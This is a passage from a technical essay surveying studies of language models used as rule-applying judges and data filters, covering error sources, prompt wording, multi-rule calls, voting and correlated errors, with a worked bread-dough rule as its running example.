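Choosing the wrong guideline was the largest cause in both columns, but on a compliant reply the judge could name the wrong guideline and still be right that the reply broke none. In one example, an agent said a polite goodbye after transferring a caller. GPT-5 matched the reply to the guideline on transfers instead of the one on ending calls, but correctly found no violation. That mistake would not have affected a yes/no filter.

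All 256 errors on violating replies were missed violations. The agent's altered behaviour often resembled a different step in the workflow, so the judge matched the reply to that step and found it compliant. For example, an agent that should ask for a policy number might instead ask for a phone number, which a later step requires. A judge that matches the reply to the later step will approve it. Requiring the judge to name the rule it applied, rather than only answer yes, makes this error visible.

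In the 41 cases of non-equivalent behaviour, the judge had accepted something that resembled what the guideline required. Under one airline guideline, the agent should transfer a caller who reported a damaged mobility aid and wanted compensation "to a human agent or claims workflow". The agent instead took down the claim details itself. GPT-5 approved on the grounds that the agent had started a claims workflow. Yang and colleagues count this as an error because no transfer took place, though the guideline's wording leaves some room for GPT-5's reading. A sign of such errors is that the judge's reason calls a substitute good enough, often with a word like "satisfies" or "effectively".

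Another 33 misses occurred because the judge ignored evidence. Of these, 31 were in healthcare, where the judge overlooked that an action was plainly missing, such as a request to upload a document.

### Why one strictness setting cannot fix both errors

Yang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 was too strict on compliant replies and too loose on violating ones. This follows partly from the definitions, because the only possible error on a compliant reply is a false alarm and the only possible error on a violating reply is a miss. Any judge that makes both kinds of error therefore fits the description.

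The causes of the mistakes are stronger evidence. GPT-5 required calendar dates from an agent that had correctly read back the customer's phrase, "this year's policy term", but accepted another agent's use of a claim form in place of a transfer. A stricter prompt might catch the missing transfer, but it would probably produce more complaints about dates. Strictness also has little to do with the most common mistake, choosing the wrong guideline.

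Liu and colleagues measured this tradeoff by giving Gemini 3 Flash five prompts, from permissive to strict. As the prompts became stricter, the model rejected more of the false claims but also more of the true ones. The strictest prompt told the model to list the parts of each claim and check them all, but it still did worse on the new false claims than on ordinary ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell on the same tradeoff curve as Gemini, which suggests that it accepted fewer false claims because it was more cautious, not because it reasoned better.

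The trade-off between catching violations and passing compliant replies varies by judge, however. On Yang and colleagues' dialogues, Gemini 3 Pro caught between 91% and 95% of the violations, far more than GPT-5. In healthcare and insurance, it scored within half a point of GPT-5 on compliant replies, so changing the judge reduced misses with almost no change in false alarms. On the airline dialogues, it scored about four points lower than GPT-5 on compliant replies.

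Training models to judge has had mixed results. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 1,400 airline examples, and the trained model judged more whole dialogues correctly than GPT-5 in all three domains. The training and test dialogues came from the same generator, so the model may have partly learned what that generator's violations look like. Liu and colleagues trained the same model on their own kind of claims, and it mainly became more likely to reject any claim.

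For the folding rule, a judge could wrongly reject the 76% dough and wrongly accept the 55% dough made with 70% rye flour. Telling the judge to be stricter might correct the second error but would not correct the first, so the developer has to treat them as separate faults.

### Exceptions and rules that modify other rules

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested judges on rules that depend on each other. A judge reads a conversation between a user and a chatbot, along with a safety policy, and lists every rule that the chatbot violated. Yes therefore means "violated", and a false yes is a false accusation. Each of the 1,000 conversations comes with a policy at each of three levels:

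- At the lowest level, the judge can assess each rule separately. Some rules are decoys that fit the topic but that nothing in the conversation triggers.
- The middle level adds exceptions, which can waive a rule, and conditional rules, which can make one stricter.
- The top level keeps this structure but expresses the policy in invented concepts, so the judge can't rely on familiar safety rules.

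| GPT-5.5 | Lowest | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rules per policy | 16.1 | 28.7 | 33.0 |
| Exact list of violated rules | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Disagreement rate | 10.3% | 15.3% | 30.8% |

The disagreement rate is the number of violations the judge wrongly reported or missed, divided by the number of rules that the judge, the labels or both marked as violated. It is a fairer measure than requiring an exact match, where one mistake among 33 rules makes the whole list count as wrong.

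Errors in the labels also lower the exact-match scores. Three models set each label by majority vote, and experts agreed with more than 90% of a sample of the labels. If 1% of the labels were wrong, independently, a perfect judge would match the whole list in about 85% of cases at the lowest level and 72% at the highest.

At the lowest level, decoys caused few of the errors. Most came from rules that the conversation clearly settled one way or the other. In a sample of GPT-5.5's errors on such rules, 54% involved matching words without checking the rule's scope. For example, one rule forbade the chatbot to suggest that an AI could earn co-authorship by writing a large amount of text. The chatbot had said that "some might argue" it deserved credit, but that most guidelines ruled it out. GPT-5.5 reported a violation. In its explanation, it treated the "some might argue" remark as the chatbot's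 own suggestion and left out the denial.

When GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted a decoy, it had usually ignored a qualifier in the rule (58% of the sampled cases). For example, one rule banned exact deadlines for deleting biometric data. The chatbot had suggested deleting the data "after the event, perhaps". GPT-5.5 described this as a recommendation about deletion timing and left out the word "exact" in its reason.

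At the middle level, exceptions became the main source of error for most models. Models often applied an exception because one phrase resembled its trigger, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out. In an example from the top level, an exception covered users who asked only about the ethics of balancing religious freedom against child welfare. The user asked about that but also wanted practical criteria for moderating videos. GPT-5.5 labeled the request "exclusively" ethical based on a single message and judged that the chatbot had broken the exception's requirements.

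A judge that mishandles an exception can make a data filter accept or reject the wrong items. Suppose the folding rule excluded doughs made entirely of rye. A judge that overlooked this exception would wrongly accept an all-rye dough with 70% water. If it instead applied the exception whenever the word "rye" appeared, it would wrongly reject a mostly wheat dough with the same share of water.

Conditional rules caused more trouble at the top level, especially for weaker models. A typical one required the chatbot to add a further warning if the user was a journalist, in order to comply with rule 16. If the warning was missing, the correct answer was that the chatbot had violated rule 16. GPT-5.5 listed the conditional rule as a separate violation in 2% of cases at the middle level and 26% at the top. This is partly a mistake about which rules to list, and it would do little harm in a filter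 that only checks whether the chatbot broke any rule.

Zhang and colleagues also asked judges about each rule separately, giving them the relevant parts of the policy already organised. GPT-5.5's exact-match rate rose from 35.3% to 51.5% at the middle level, but fell from 54.0% to 47.8% at the lowest and barely changed at the top. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, an open-weight model for applying custom policies, improved from 2.0% to 42.3% at the middle level. The gains may come from asking about one rule at a time, from presenting each rule with its exceptions, or from both.

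### Whether judges lean towards yes

Judges that mark answers against a reference seem to err towards acceptance. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 small open-weight models as judges of answers to maths, science and general reasoning questions. Each judge saw the question, the reference and a model's answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The best judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. When the top three judges gave quick one-word verdicts, roughly 60% to 65% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers.

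Phi-4 may lean toward yes more strongly than that share suggests, depending on how many of the answers were wrong. If 80% of the answers were correct and 62.5% of Phi-4's errors were false yes verdicts, it would have accepted about 33% of the wrong answers and rejected only about 5% of the correct ones. If half the answers were wrong, the figures would be 13% and 8%.

A plausible argument can also mislead a judge. When Qwen2.5-3B reasoned at length instead of answering at once, its accuracy as a judge on one set of maths problems fell from 96.0% to 85.5%. The errors clustered on answers with partly correct working and a wrong final result. According to Laddha and colleagues, the judge followed the working and failed to check the result independently. A judge making this error would praise the method in its stated reason without comparing the final answers.

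A prompt that told judges to give partial credit had a similar effect on LLaMA-3.1-8B, whose accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6% as it began to accept wrong answers with plausible reasoning. Qwen3-14B's accuracy changed by only about 0.1 percentage points.

The small relevance judges were even more biased towards yes. On one of Yu and colleagues' two collections, 23.4% of Qwen-3-8B's verdicts were false yeses and 2.8% were false noes. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 44.8% and 1.7%.

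But GPT-4o had a strong bias in the opposite direction when it graded the answers about South Korean fire-safety law. So the direction of error depends on the judge, the prompt and the material, and a developer has to measure it for each filter.

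## Wording the rule and the prompt

No single level of strictness corrects all of a judge's errors, so the developer also has to make more specific choices, starting with how many rules to put in each prompt.

### One rule per call or many

Checking 200 rules against 10,000 tasks one pair at a time takes two million calls, whereas a prompt that lists all 200 rules needs 10,000. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) measures how listing rules together changes a judge's verdicts. The test used 500 exchanges between a user and a chatbot, and 57 rules from a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Six judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, answered yes if the chatbot had broken a rule. Each judge assessed every rule in a separate call, and also assessed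 all 57 in a single call, giving a verdict on each rule and then on the whole set. The researchers repeated every call five times.

Judges found fewer violations of the same rule when it appeared in the full set of rules. The difference was statistically significant for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, and the judges almost always became more lenient. Many of the largest shifts involved style rules, such as "Be concise and conversational". But judges also became more lenient on rules that OpenAI lets nobody override, such as the rule on preventing imminent real-world harm.

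In one exchange, a slightly drunk passenger asked a chatbot whether to take over from a drunker driver, and the chatbot said yes. GPT-OSS-120B reasoned at length and found a violation when its prompt contained only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, but it dismissed that rule in two short sentences when the prompt contained all 57 rules.

Liao and colleagues also compared each judge's verdict on the whole set with its separate verdicts. They counted yes as 1, unsure as ½ and no as 0. Because breaking one rule breaks the set, a consistent judge satisfies:

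verdict on the whole set = highest of the separate verdicts

The share of exchanges that failed this test rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Within a single call, the judges' overall verdicts almost always matched their rule-by-rule lists, so the inconsistency came from judging individual rules differently across calls, not from combining the verdicts wrongly.

The inconsistency rate rises partly because each added rule gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a judge checks each rule in a separate call and wrongly reports a violation in 2% of calls, independently. With two rules, about 4% of exchanges that break no rules would receive at least one false report, and with 57 rules about 68% would. The inconsistency rate would then rise even if the judge's verdict on the full set were always right. Without correct answers, the study can't show whether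 the separate verdicts or those on the full set were better. A judge that sees only the rule "Be creative" may find fault with almost any reply, and seeing the other rules may make it less strict. However, Liao and colleagues cite RubricEval, an earlier benchmark on which separate calls gave better results.

Their attempts to reduce the inconsistency had mixed results:

- **Prompting.** Forcing the judge to give a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict reduced inconsistency for three judges and increased it for two, including Claude Haiku 5.5.
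- **Training.** The researchers trained Gemma-4-31B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its verdict on the full set matched the combination of its original separate verdicts. Inconsistency on new exchanges fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The trained model would also have learned any errors in those separate verdicts.
- **Rewriting the rules.** One model revised the rules while another searched for exchanges that remained ambiguous. The two best revisions made 17.8% and 21.4% of exchanges consistent and 4.0% newly inconsistent. Both revisions added exemptions and an explicit order of priority among the rules.

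Ranking the rules by priority does not reliably reduce inconsistency either. When Liao and colleagues restored the Model Spec's five levels of authority, inconsistency fell for three judges, rose for two and did not change significantly for the sixth. Priorities also matter less for a collection of baking advice, where few rules conflict.

Peng and colleagues tested six judges with several criteria per call on a fifth of RuVerBench, which has right answers to compare against. On research reports, batching the criteria changed balanced accuracy by anywhere from −6.5 to +2.3 points. On coding transcripts, every judge lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria. The changes for four of the judges on transcripts are shown below, in points relative to one criterion per call.

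| Criteria per call | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.1 | Seed 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20.0 | −8.9 | −4.9 | −1.9 |
| 3 | −25.6 | −27.8 | −19.3 | −11.5 |
| 4 | −31.3 | −26.0 | −23.0 | −15.7 |
| 5 | −19.7 | −31.6 | −35.4 | −25.8 |

Kimi K2.6 scored 84.3% on the full set of transcripts, so a loss of 31 points would leave it close to chance. Batching several criteria into one call saves the most money on long transcripts, because separate calls mean paying to process the whole transcript again for each criterion, but it also reduced accuracy the most on those transcripts. For short tasks, a developer could try two or three criteria per call, but should first compare the verdicts with those from separate calls.

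### Strict or flexible instructions

Peng and colleagues also tested two additions to their standard prompt. In the strict version, they told the judge to answer yes only if the output met the criterion explicitly and completely, and no if anything was implicit, ambiguous or partial. In the flexible version, they asked it to accept any wording with the same meaning. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in points, from the standard prompt.

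| | Reports, flexible | Reports, strict | Transcripts, flexible | Transcripts, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.8 | −4.0 | −2.5 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.3 | −2.5 | −8.1 | −1.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | +2.4 | −2.9 | −4.1 | −4.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.8 | +2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.5 | −2.6 | −5.6 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.7 | +0.4 | −5.2 | +11.8 |

On transcripts, the strict instruction raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt. The two weakest judges on transcripts did gain the most from the strict instruction, but Kimi, the strongest of the six, lost more than GPT-OSS-120B gained. The table is better evidence that an instruction's effect depends on the judge than that strong judges are unaffected by it.

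Even the large changes could come from a few verdicts. The test used only about 170 transcript items, so each of the two smallest categories probably had just three or four items whose true answer was no. Changing the verdict on one of those items would move the overall score by three or four points. A developer who compares prompts on a similarly small sample could easily choose one that scored best by luck.

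Specific instructions about what to accept and reject may work better than one overall level of strictness. RuVerBench's human annotators, for example, had to accept paraphrases but treat numbers, dates and formats strictly. They also had to answer no if an output covered a related topic but left out a required qualifier, and to count only what an agent did, not what it planned to do. The folding rule could likewise accept any description of wet dough but require stated percentages to fall within the limits. The judges received shorter prompts, so the benchmark doesn't show how much the annotators' instructions would have helped them.

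### Splitting a rule into single conditions

A developer can also split each rule into its conditions and ask about one condition per call. For the folding rule, the first question would be whether the task concerns bread dough, and the second whether the water is within the range. This prevents the judge from accepting the modelling dough on the water condition alone. Separate answers also show which condition caused a rejection, and the developer can check any numeric condition with code instead.

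Some indirect evidence suggests that simpler criteria are easier to judge. In *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* (2026), Claessens, Simon and colleagues had three models from 2025 or earlier check 341 patient-trial pairs, one criterion at a time. The models disagreed with doctors more often on criteria with more words. But the researchers did not split the long criteria and retest them, and long criteria may also concern harder medical questions.

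The cost of splitting is that errors multiply. If a task truly meets all n conditions, and the judge recognises each with probability r, independently, then:

share of true matches kept = rⁿ

Suppose every verdict on a single condition is right 95% of the time.

| Conditions | True matches kept | Tasks wrongly kept when exactly one condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 90% | 4.8% |
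| 5 | 77% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 60% | 3.2% |

With ten conditions, the filter loses 40% of the good tasks. To keep 90% of them, the judge would need to be right about 99% of the time on each condition. But splitting the rule into conditions makes the filter very good at rejecting clear mismatches, since a task that fails two of the ten gets through only about one time in 600.

These figures assume independent errors, so they overstate the losses if the same confusing tasks cause several errors at once. If the errors coincided completely, the filter would still keep 95% of the true matches. When a rule applies if any one of several conditions holds, false yes verdicts accumulate instead, as they do when a judge checks for a violation of any of 57 rules.

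Splitting a rule can also remove the context the judge needs to apply a condition sensibly. A judge that sees only "Is the water between 65 and 75%?" has no basis for accepting 76%. The developer can avoid this by including the whole rule in each prompt but asking about only one condition. Splitting helps most with rules that have two or three conditions the judge tends to overlook, and least with a long checklist it already handles well.

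### What to show the judge

A judge needs more than the item itself to apply some rules. To decide whether an answer is faithful to a document, for example, it needs the document. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested the same three judges on 1,100 claims with and without the source document. The judges' balanced accuracy was 57% to 59% without it and 78% to 80% with it. The most expensive judge did much worse without the document than the cheapest did with it, despite costing 10 to 17 times as much.

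Giving the model more material did not always help. In one test, researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to check sentences from news summaries for factual errors, giving it the original article, a correct human-written summary, both, or neither.

| Shown with the summary | Correct sentences wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 56.5% |
| Article | 31% | 76.9% |
| Human summary | 85% | 55.2% |
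| Article and human summary | 70% | 61.8% |

Adding the correct human summary to the article made the judge much worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge compared the two summaries, which is easier than searching the article, and flagged accurate sentences that the human summary didn't cover. On questions with only one correct answer, the judge did better with a reference answer (about 92% balanced accuracy) than with the source (85%).

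A developer could make the same mistake by showing the judge an example of a task that fits the rule. Many different tasks can fit, so the judge might reject a good task because it doesn't resemble the example. Kumar and colleagues did not test this.

On answers to questions, giving the judge a source that belonged to another question raised false alarms per error-free answer from 12.4 with no source to 20.9, while the right source lowered them to 7.5. The judge also found more of the real errors with the wrong source, probably because it flagged more text overall. A bug that attaches documents to the wrong items could therefore go unnoticed if the developer checks only how many bad items the filter catches.

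Adding up to ten irrelevant documents to the right source did less harm, costing 2 to 5 points of recall. Several other changes to the material affected false alarms:

- Showing only the sentences most relevant to each claim, about 11% of the source, kept 98% of the recall but raised false alarms from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer.
- Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint lowered false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88, and recall fell by half a point.
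- Stating exactly what counted as an error removed about 3.6 false alarms per error-free answer, the largest reduction from any of the inputs.
- Having the judge restate a long source before giving its verdict lowered its accuracy from 70.0% to 66.5%.

Citations are the easiest of these to adopt in a filter. A judge that must quote the passage giving the water content is less likely to rely on the topic, and a program can check that the quotation appears in the task. Selecting excerpts is riskier for agent transcripts, because a single violation in the omitted part would change the answer.

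Most of these tests used one inexpensive judge, and the comparisons of excerpts and citations used only 166 answers. Kumar and colleagues at Hosho wrote down 83 predictions before running the experiments. They tested 81, and only 32 met the standard they had set. There is good evidence that the right source helps, but the smaller effects may not carry over to another judge.

### Purpose, borderline examples and "unsure"

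Stating a rule's purpose gives the judge a basis for deciding cases that the wording doesn't cover. The story experiments of Nunes and colleagues don't show how much this helps, because every story stated the purpose. In a related test, Kumar and colleagues asked a judge whether a response satisfied every constraint in its instructions, instead of whether it was good, but didn't explain why the constraints existed. The judge wrongly faulted 41% of the satisfied constraints, down from 55%. But when a model revised its responses using the judge's reports, the more specific question brought no measurable improvement.

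Borderline examples can show where a limit lies, but *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* found that a set skewed towards yes can make the judge too lenient. Including one example from each side of the limit, with the reason for each answer, is safer. The developer also has to keep these examples out of the test set. If the prompt states that a 76% dough is a yes, the judge can get that dough right just by copying the answer.

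A judge that can answer "unsure" doesn't have to guess when an item lacks information. Liao and colleagues allowed "unsure" throughout, but did not compare the same judges with and without it. Their numerical scale is useful for combining answers. If all the conditions of a rule must hold, the combined answer is the lowest of the separate answers. Suppose a rule requires bread dough with a certain water content, and the amount of water is unknown. Modelling dough gets a "no" because it fails the bread condition, while bread dough gets "unsure".

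The developer then has to decide what happens to the unsure items. Claessens and colleagues resolved missing or contradictory information in the patient's favour, because they wanted the screening to miss as few eligible patients as possible. A developer selecting training examples from a large pool can drop unsure items, but has more reason to remove them or send them to a person when filtering out hazardous documents.

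"Unsure" helps only if the judge uses it on items it would otherwise get wrong. Small judges that are as confident when wrong as when right, like those Yu and colleagues tested, might rarely choose it. "Unsure" also has to be separate from "does not apply". RuVerBench's prompt for coding transcripts offered only "success" and "fail", and did not specify which to choose when the situation a criterion described never arose. This may be partly why GPT-5.4 tended to fail agents for not meeting requirements that nothing had triggered.

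### Checking the output

The program that reads a judge's replies can record a correct verdict as the wrong one. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, used Claude Haiku 4.5 to grade a small model's answers to quiz questions. Their first run recorded 190 verdicts of CORRECT, 10 of RETRACTED and none of INCORRECT. The program had searched each reply for "CORRECT", which is also part of "INCORRECT", so it recorded every INCORRECT verdict as CORRECT.

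They noticed the mistake because a model with 1.5 billion parameters could not have answered every question correctly, and they had read some of its wrong answers. They fixed the program by matching whole words and looking for INCORRECT first. In a data filter, the same mistake would keep every item the judge had rejected.

A text search can misread other labels too, since "eligible" occurs in "ineligible", "applicable" in "not applicable", and "no" in "unknown". It is safer to have the judge put its verdict in a separate field and accept only an exact match with YES, NO or UNSURE. Before using the verdicts, the developer can count how often each label occurs and run a few items with obvious answers through the whole pipeline. Saving the judge's full replies lets the developer correct a parsing error without paying for the verdicts again.

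Some replies contain no valid verdict. In *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025), Ali, Brack and colleagues built a filter for web pages in 35 languages and tested models that scored educational value from 0 to 5. A substantial share of the scores from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model were invalid, as were a noticeable share from an 8-billion-parameter one. The three larger models they selected gave few or no invalid scores. These models are now old, and a yes or no is easier to produce than a score, but the researchers' advice to require, at minimum, a consistently low rate of invalid replies still applies to any cheap judge.

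A filter also needs a rule for the invalid replies that remain. Peng and colleagues gave them random labels, which is reasonable in a benchmark because it stops a judge from improving its score by not answering. It would be a poor choice in a filter. Suppose 200 of 10,000 replies are invalid, and 10 of those 200 items are true matches. Random labels would admit about 95 bad items to save about 5 good ones, while dropping all 200 would lose only 10 good ones. Before dropping them, the developer should retry the calls and check whether the failures are concentrated in one language or type of task.

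When a call contains several rules, the judge also needs to repeat each rule's identifier next to its verdict, as Peng and colleagues required. Without identifiers, one skipped verdict could shift all the later ones onto the wrong rules.

### Rewriting the folding rule

The original rule was "Bread dough with 65 to 75% water by flour weight should be folded, not kneaded." This version gives each of the five original tasks a clear answer:

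> Advice: Fold this dough instead of kneading it.
>
> Reason: Wet dough sticks to the hands and is awkward to knead.
>
> Answer YES if both conditions hold.
>
> 1. The task is about bread dough. Gluten-free dough and machine-kneaded dough do not count.
> 2. The dough is wet. If the task gives figures, the water must weigh 65% to 85% (inclusive) of the total flour weight. If it gives a range, the whole range must fit. If it gives no figures, a description such as "wet" or "very sticky" is enough.
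>
> Answer NO if either condition fails, even if the other is unclear. Answer UNSURE if the task is about bread dough but gives no sign of how wet it is.
>
> For example, 320 g of water with 400 g of flour is 80%, so the answer is YES. With 240 g of water it is 60%, so the answer is NO.

| Change | What it settles |
|---|---|
| The upper limit rises to 85% | The 76% dough is a yes, and the 110% crumpet batter is still a no |
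| The rule compares water with "all the flour together" | The recipe with 500 g flour and 350 g water comes to 70%, not 41%, so it is a yes |
| The range refers only to water | The 55% dough is a no, with or without 70% rye flour |
| A description can replace the figures | The very sticky dough is a yes |
| A range must fit completely | A dough with 60 to 70% water is a no |
| The first condition excludes some doughs | Gluten-free dough and dough for a mixer are a no |
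| The rule gives its reason | The judge has some guidance on cases that the conditions don't cover |
| There is one example on each side | The judge sees how to calculate, and the five test tasks stay out of the prompt |

Some of these answers are the developer's choices. A baker might reasonably want the advice for a dough with 60 to 70% water, or set the upper limit at 80%. The rewritten rule states these choices explicitly, so anyone who disagrees can change them.

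The new rule is also about ten times as long, which gives the judge more to misread. A developer with hundreds of rules would probably have a model draft the longer versions, and that model could add conditions nobody wanted. Before adopting the new wording, the developer can test both versions on the same labelled baking tasks, including tasks that fall just outside each condition. If changing 75 to 85 in the original sentence works as well, the shorter rule is the better choice.

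## Judging again: repeated votes, second models and panels

Even with a carefully worded rule, a judge will get some verdicts wrong. The developer can run the same judge several times or add other models, and combine the verdicts. This helps with errors that vary from one verdict to the next, but not with errors that recur. If a judge wrongly rejects the 76% dough in nine runs out of ten, a majority vote will reject it almost every time.

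### Random and consistent errors

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. Each item has its own probability of receiving the right verdict on a single run. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs raises that probability towards 100% if it starts above 50%, and lowers it towards 0% if it starts below.

| Right on one run | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
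|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% | 10% |

Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore gain very different amounts from voting. If a judge has a 90% chance of being right on every item, five votes raise its accuracy to 99%. Suppose another judge, out of 100 items, is always right on 80, always wrong on 5, and right two-thirds of the time on the other 15. It also averages 90%, but five votes raise it only to about 92%, and more votes can never raise it above 95%.

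Peng and colleagues tested voting with six models on a fifth of RuVerBench. Voting improved scores on both research reports and coding transcripts, with larger gains on transcripts. Most of the gain came within three to five votes, which the researchers suggest as a starting point. They attribute the plateau after that to errors that a judge makes consistently.

A developer can estimate the most that voting could reduce a judge's error rate without having to label any items. If two runs of the judge give different yes/no verdicts on a share d of the items, voting can't lower the error rate by more than d. Voting helps only on items that the judge usually gets right, and on those items the chance of an error on one run is never greater than the chance that two runs differ.

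Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev, a classifier-like model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Over five runs on the RiceChem chemistry answers, only about 3% of Jev's verdicts changed, but about 19% differed from the teaching assistant's marks. Voting could therefore have removed at most about 3 of those 19 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Luna was less stable, giving the same verdict twice on 71 of 82 items from rating tasks, so voting may help it more.

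### Varying the wording between votes

Any error caused by a prompt's wording will recur each time the judge is run with that prompt. Zhu (2026) argues in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that such repetition measures only the randomness in the model's output. In a pilot with 20 answers, Zhu's judge gave identical scores in two runs, which produces a perfect reliability coefficient even if the scores are wrong.

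Zhu proposes having the judge score the same answers under several paraphrases of its instructions and measuring how much the scores shift. In a simulation, a judge always gave the same scores for the same wording but changed them when the wording changed. Repeated runs with one wording would give this judge an estimated reliability of 1, while three paraphrases gave 0.865 on average. The middle 90% of simulated studies gave estimates between 0.67 and 0.99, so three paraphrases can reveal a problem but measure its size poorly.

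Zhu did not run the paraphrase test on a real judge. The strict and flexible prompts on RuVerBench showed that wording matters in practice, but they were written to differ in strictness, so true paraphrases would probably have smaller effects. Still, a developer already paying for three votes can use a different wording for each at little extra cost, as long as the wordings mean the same thing. For example, changing the folding rule to say "roughly 65 to 75%" would make it a different rule.

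Zhu's main experiment shows what consistent errors might look like. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists and made 85 errors in 1,800 verdicts. It accepted 10.4% of the absent points and rejected 0.1% of the present ones. Five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of the errors. This concentration suggests that the judge misread particular criteria, which more votes would not fix. But Zhu ran the judge only once on each answer, so the experiment can't show how many of the errors would recur.

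### Combining two judges

A second model may avoid the first one's consistent errors. How much it helps depends on the correlation between their errors. Suppose that two judges each err at rate p, and that r is the correlation, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both judges always err on the same items. Then:

probability that both err = p² + r × p(1 − p)

If each judge errs on 10% of items (p = 10%), both err on 1% of items when their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0) and on 5.5% when r is 0.5. The chance that the second judge is wrong when the first is wrong therefore rises from 10% to 55%. Two judges that are both wrong on a yes/no question give the same verdict, so their shared errors look like agreement.

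The developer can combine two verdicts by keeping an item if both are yes, keeping it if either is yes, or sending disagreements to a person. The table applies these rules to the earlier pool of 10,000 items with 500 true matches. It assumes that each judge has 90% recall and 90% specificity, that the correlation between the judges is the same for matches and non-matches, and that the person is always right.

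| Rule | Recall, r = 0 | Precision, r = 0 | Recall, r = 0.5 | Precision, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 90.0% | 32.1% | 90.0% | 32.1% |
| Keep if both say yes | 81.0% | 81.0% | 85.5% | 45.0% |
| Keep if either says yes | 99.0% | 21.5% | 94.5% | 25.5% |
| Send disagreements to a person | 99.0% | 83.9% | 94.5% | 47.5% |

Requiring two yes verdicts raises precision and lowers recall somewhat, but correlated errors remove much of the benefit. About 520 non-matches get through when the correlation is 0.5, compared with 95 when the errors are independent.

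Sending disagreements to a person has the same weakness, because the person never sees the items on which both judges are wrong. The person would have to read 1,800 items if the judges' errors were independent, but only 900 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5. The correlated judges would therefore make the filter cheaper to run and appear more reliable, even though far more errors would get through.

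Removing every document that either judge flags suits a filter for hazardous material. If the 500 true matches are hazardous, one judge leaves 50 of them in the corpus, while using two judges this way leaves 5 if their errors are independent and about 28 if the correlation is 0.5. The filter also removes more harmless documents, roughly 1,800 with independent errors or 1,400 with correlated errors, compared with 950 for one judge.

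### A failure bound that assumes independence

Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, calculated an extremely low failure rate by assuming independent errors. They had a model rewrite 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a North American university mathematics competition, and had five copies of OpenAI's o3 check each rewrite. The pipeline accepted a rewrite only if all five copies approved it in two consecutive rounds. Otherwise it revised the rewrite and tried again, for up to 15 rounds.

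To get through, a flawed rewrite needs ten wrong approvals in two consecutive rounds, and 15 rounds contain 14 such pairs. If each judge approves a flawed rewrite with probability ε, independently, then:

probability that a flawed rewrite gets through ≤ 14 × ε¹⁰

Hao and colleagues set ε at 4%, which puts the bound below 10⁻¹⁰. Even at 8%, they note, it would stay below 10⁻⁸.

The 4% comes from an audit of 25 rejected rewrites that found one wrong decision, presumably a sound rewrite that the judges had rejected. But the bound depends on how often a judge approves a flawed rewrite. An audit of rejections can't measure that rate, because it leaves out the flawed rewrites that every judge approved. The researchers could have measured it by giving the judges rewrites with known flaws and counting the approvals.

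The sample is also small, and one error in 25 is consistent with a true error rate from about 0.1% to 20%. Even at 20%, the formula gives a failure probability of about one in 700,000, so the assumption of independence matters far more than the exact value of ε.

That assumption is hard to defend when all five judges are the same model with the same prompt. Hao and colleagues acknowledge using a single model family as a limitation. If 1% of flawed rewrites contained a mistake that o3 never detects, at least 1% of flawed rewrites would get through however many times o3 voted. That rate is a hundred million times the bound of 10⁻¹⁰.

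The researchers also checked a tenth of the accepted rewrites by hand, about 105 items, and found no substantive errors. This suggests that fewer than 3% of all the accepted rewrites contain one. The hand check is much better evidence of the dataset's quality than the bound, because it doesn't depend on how the judges' errors are related.

### How often different models share errors

Two 2026 studies appear to disagree about whether different models make the same mistakes. Peng and colleagues compared the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on RuVerBench. The average overlap was 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding transcripts. They call this surprisingly low and conclude that errors depend more on the model than on the difficulty of the criterion.

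Independent errors would overlap even less. Overlap is usually measured as the number of items both models misjudge divided by the number that at least one misjudges. If each model's error rate is roughly 100% minus its balanced accuracy, independent errors would overlap by about 4% on reports and 7% on transcripts. The observed overlaps are three to four times as high, which corresponds to a correlation of a little over 0.2 between two models' errors. When one model is wrong, another is also wrong about 28% of the time on reports and 34% on transcripts.

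"Overlap" could instead mean the share of one model's errors that another repeats. The overlap expected by chance would then be about 7% and 13%, and the correlation would be about 0.1. Under either definition, the models share more errors than expected by chance, but a second model would still correctly judge most of the items the first one got wrong.

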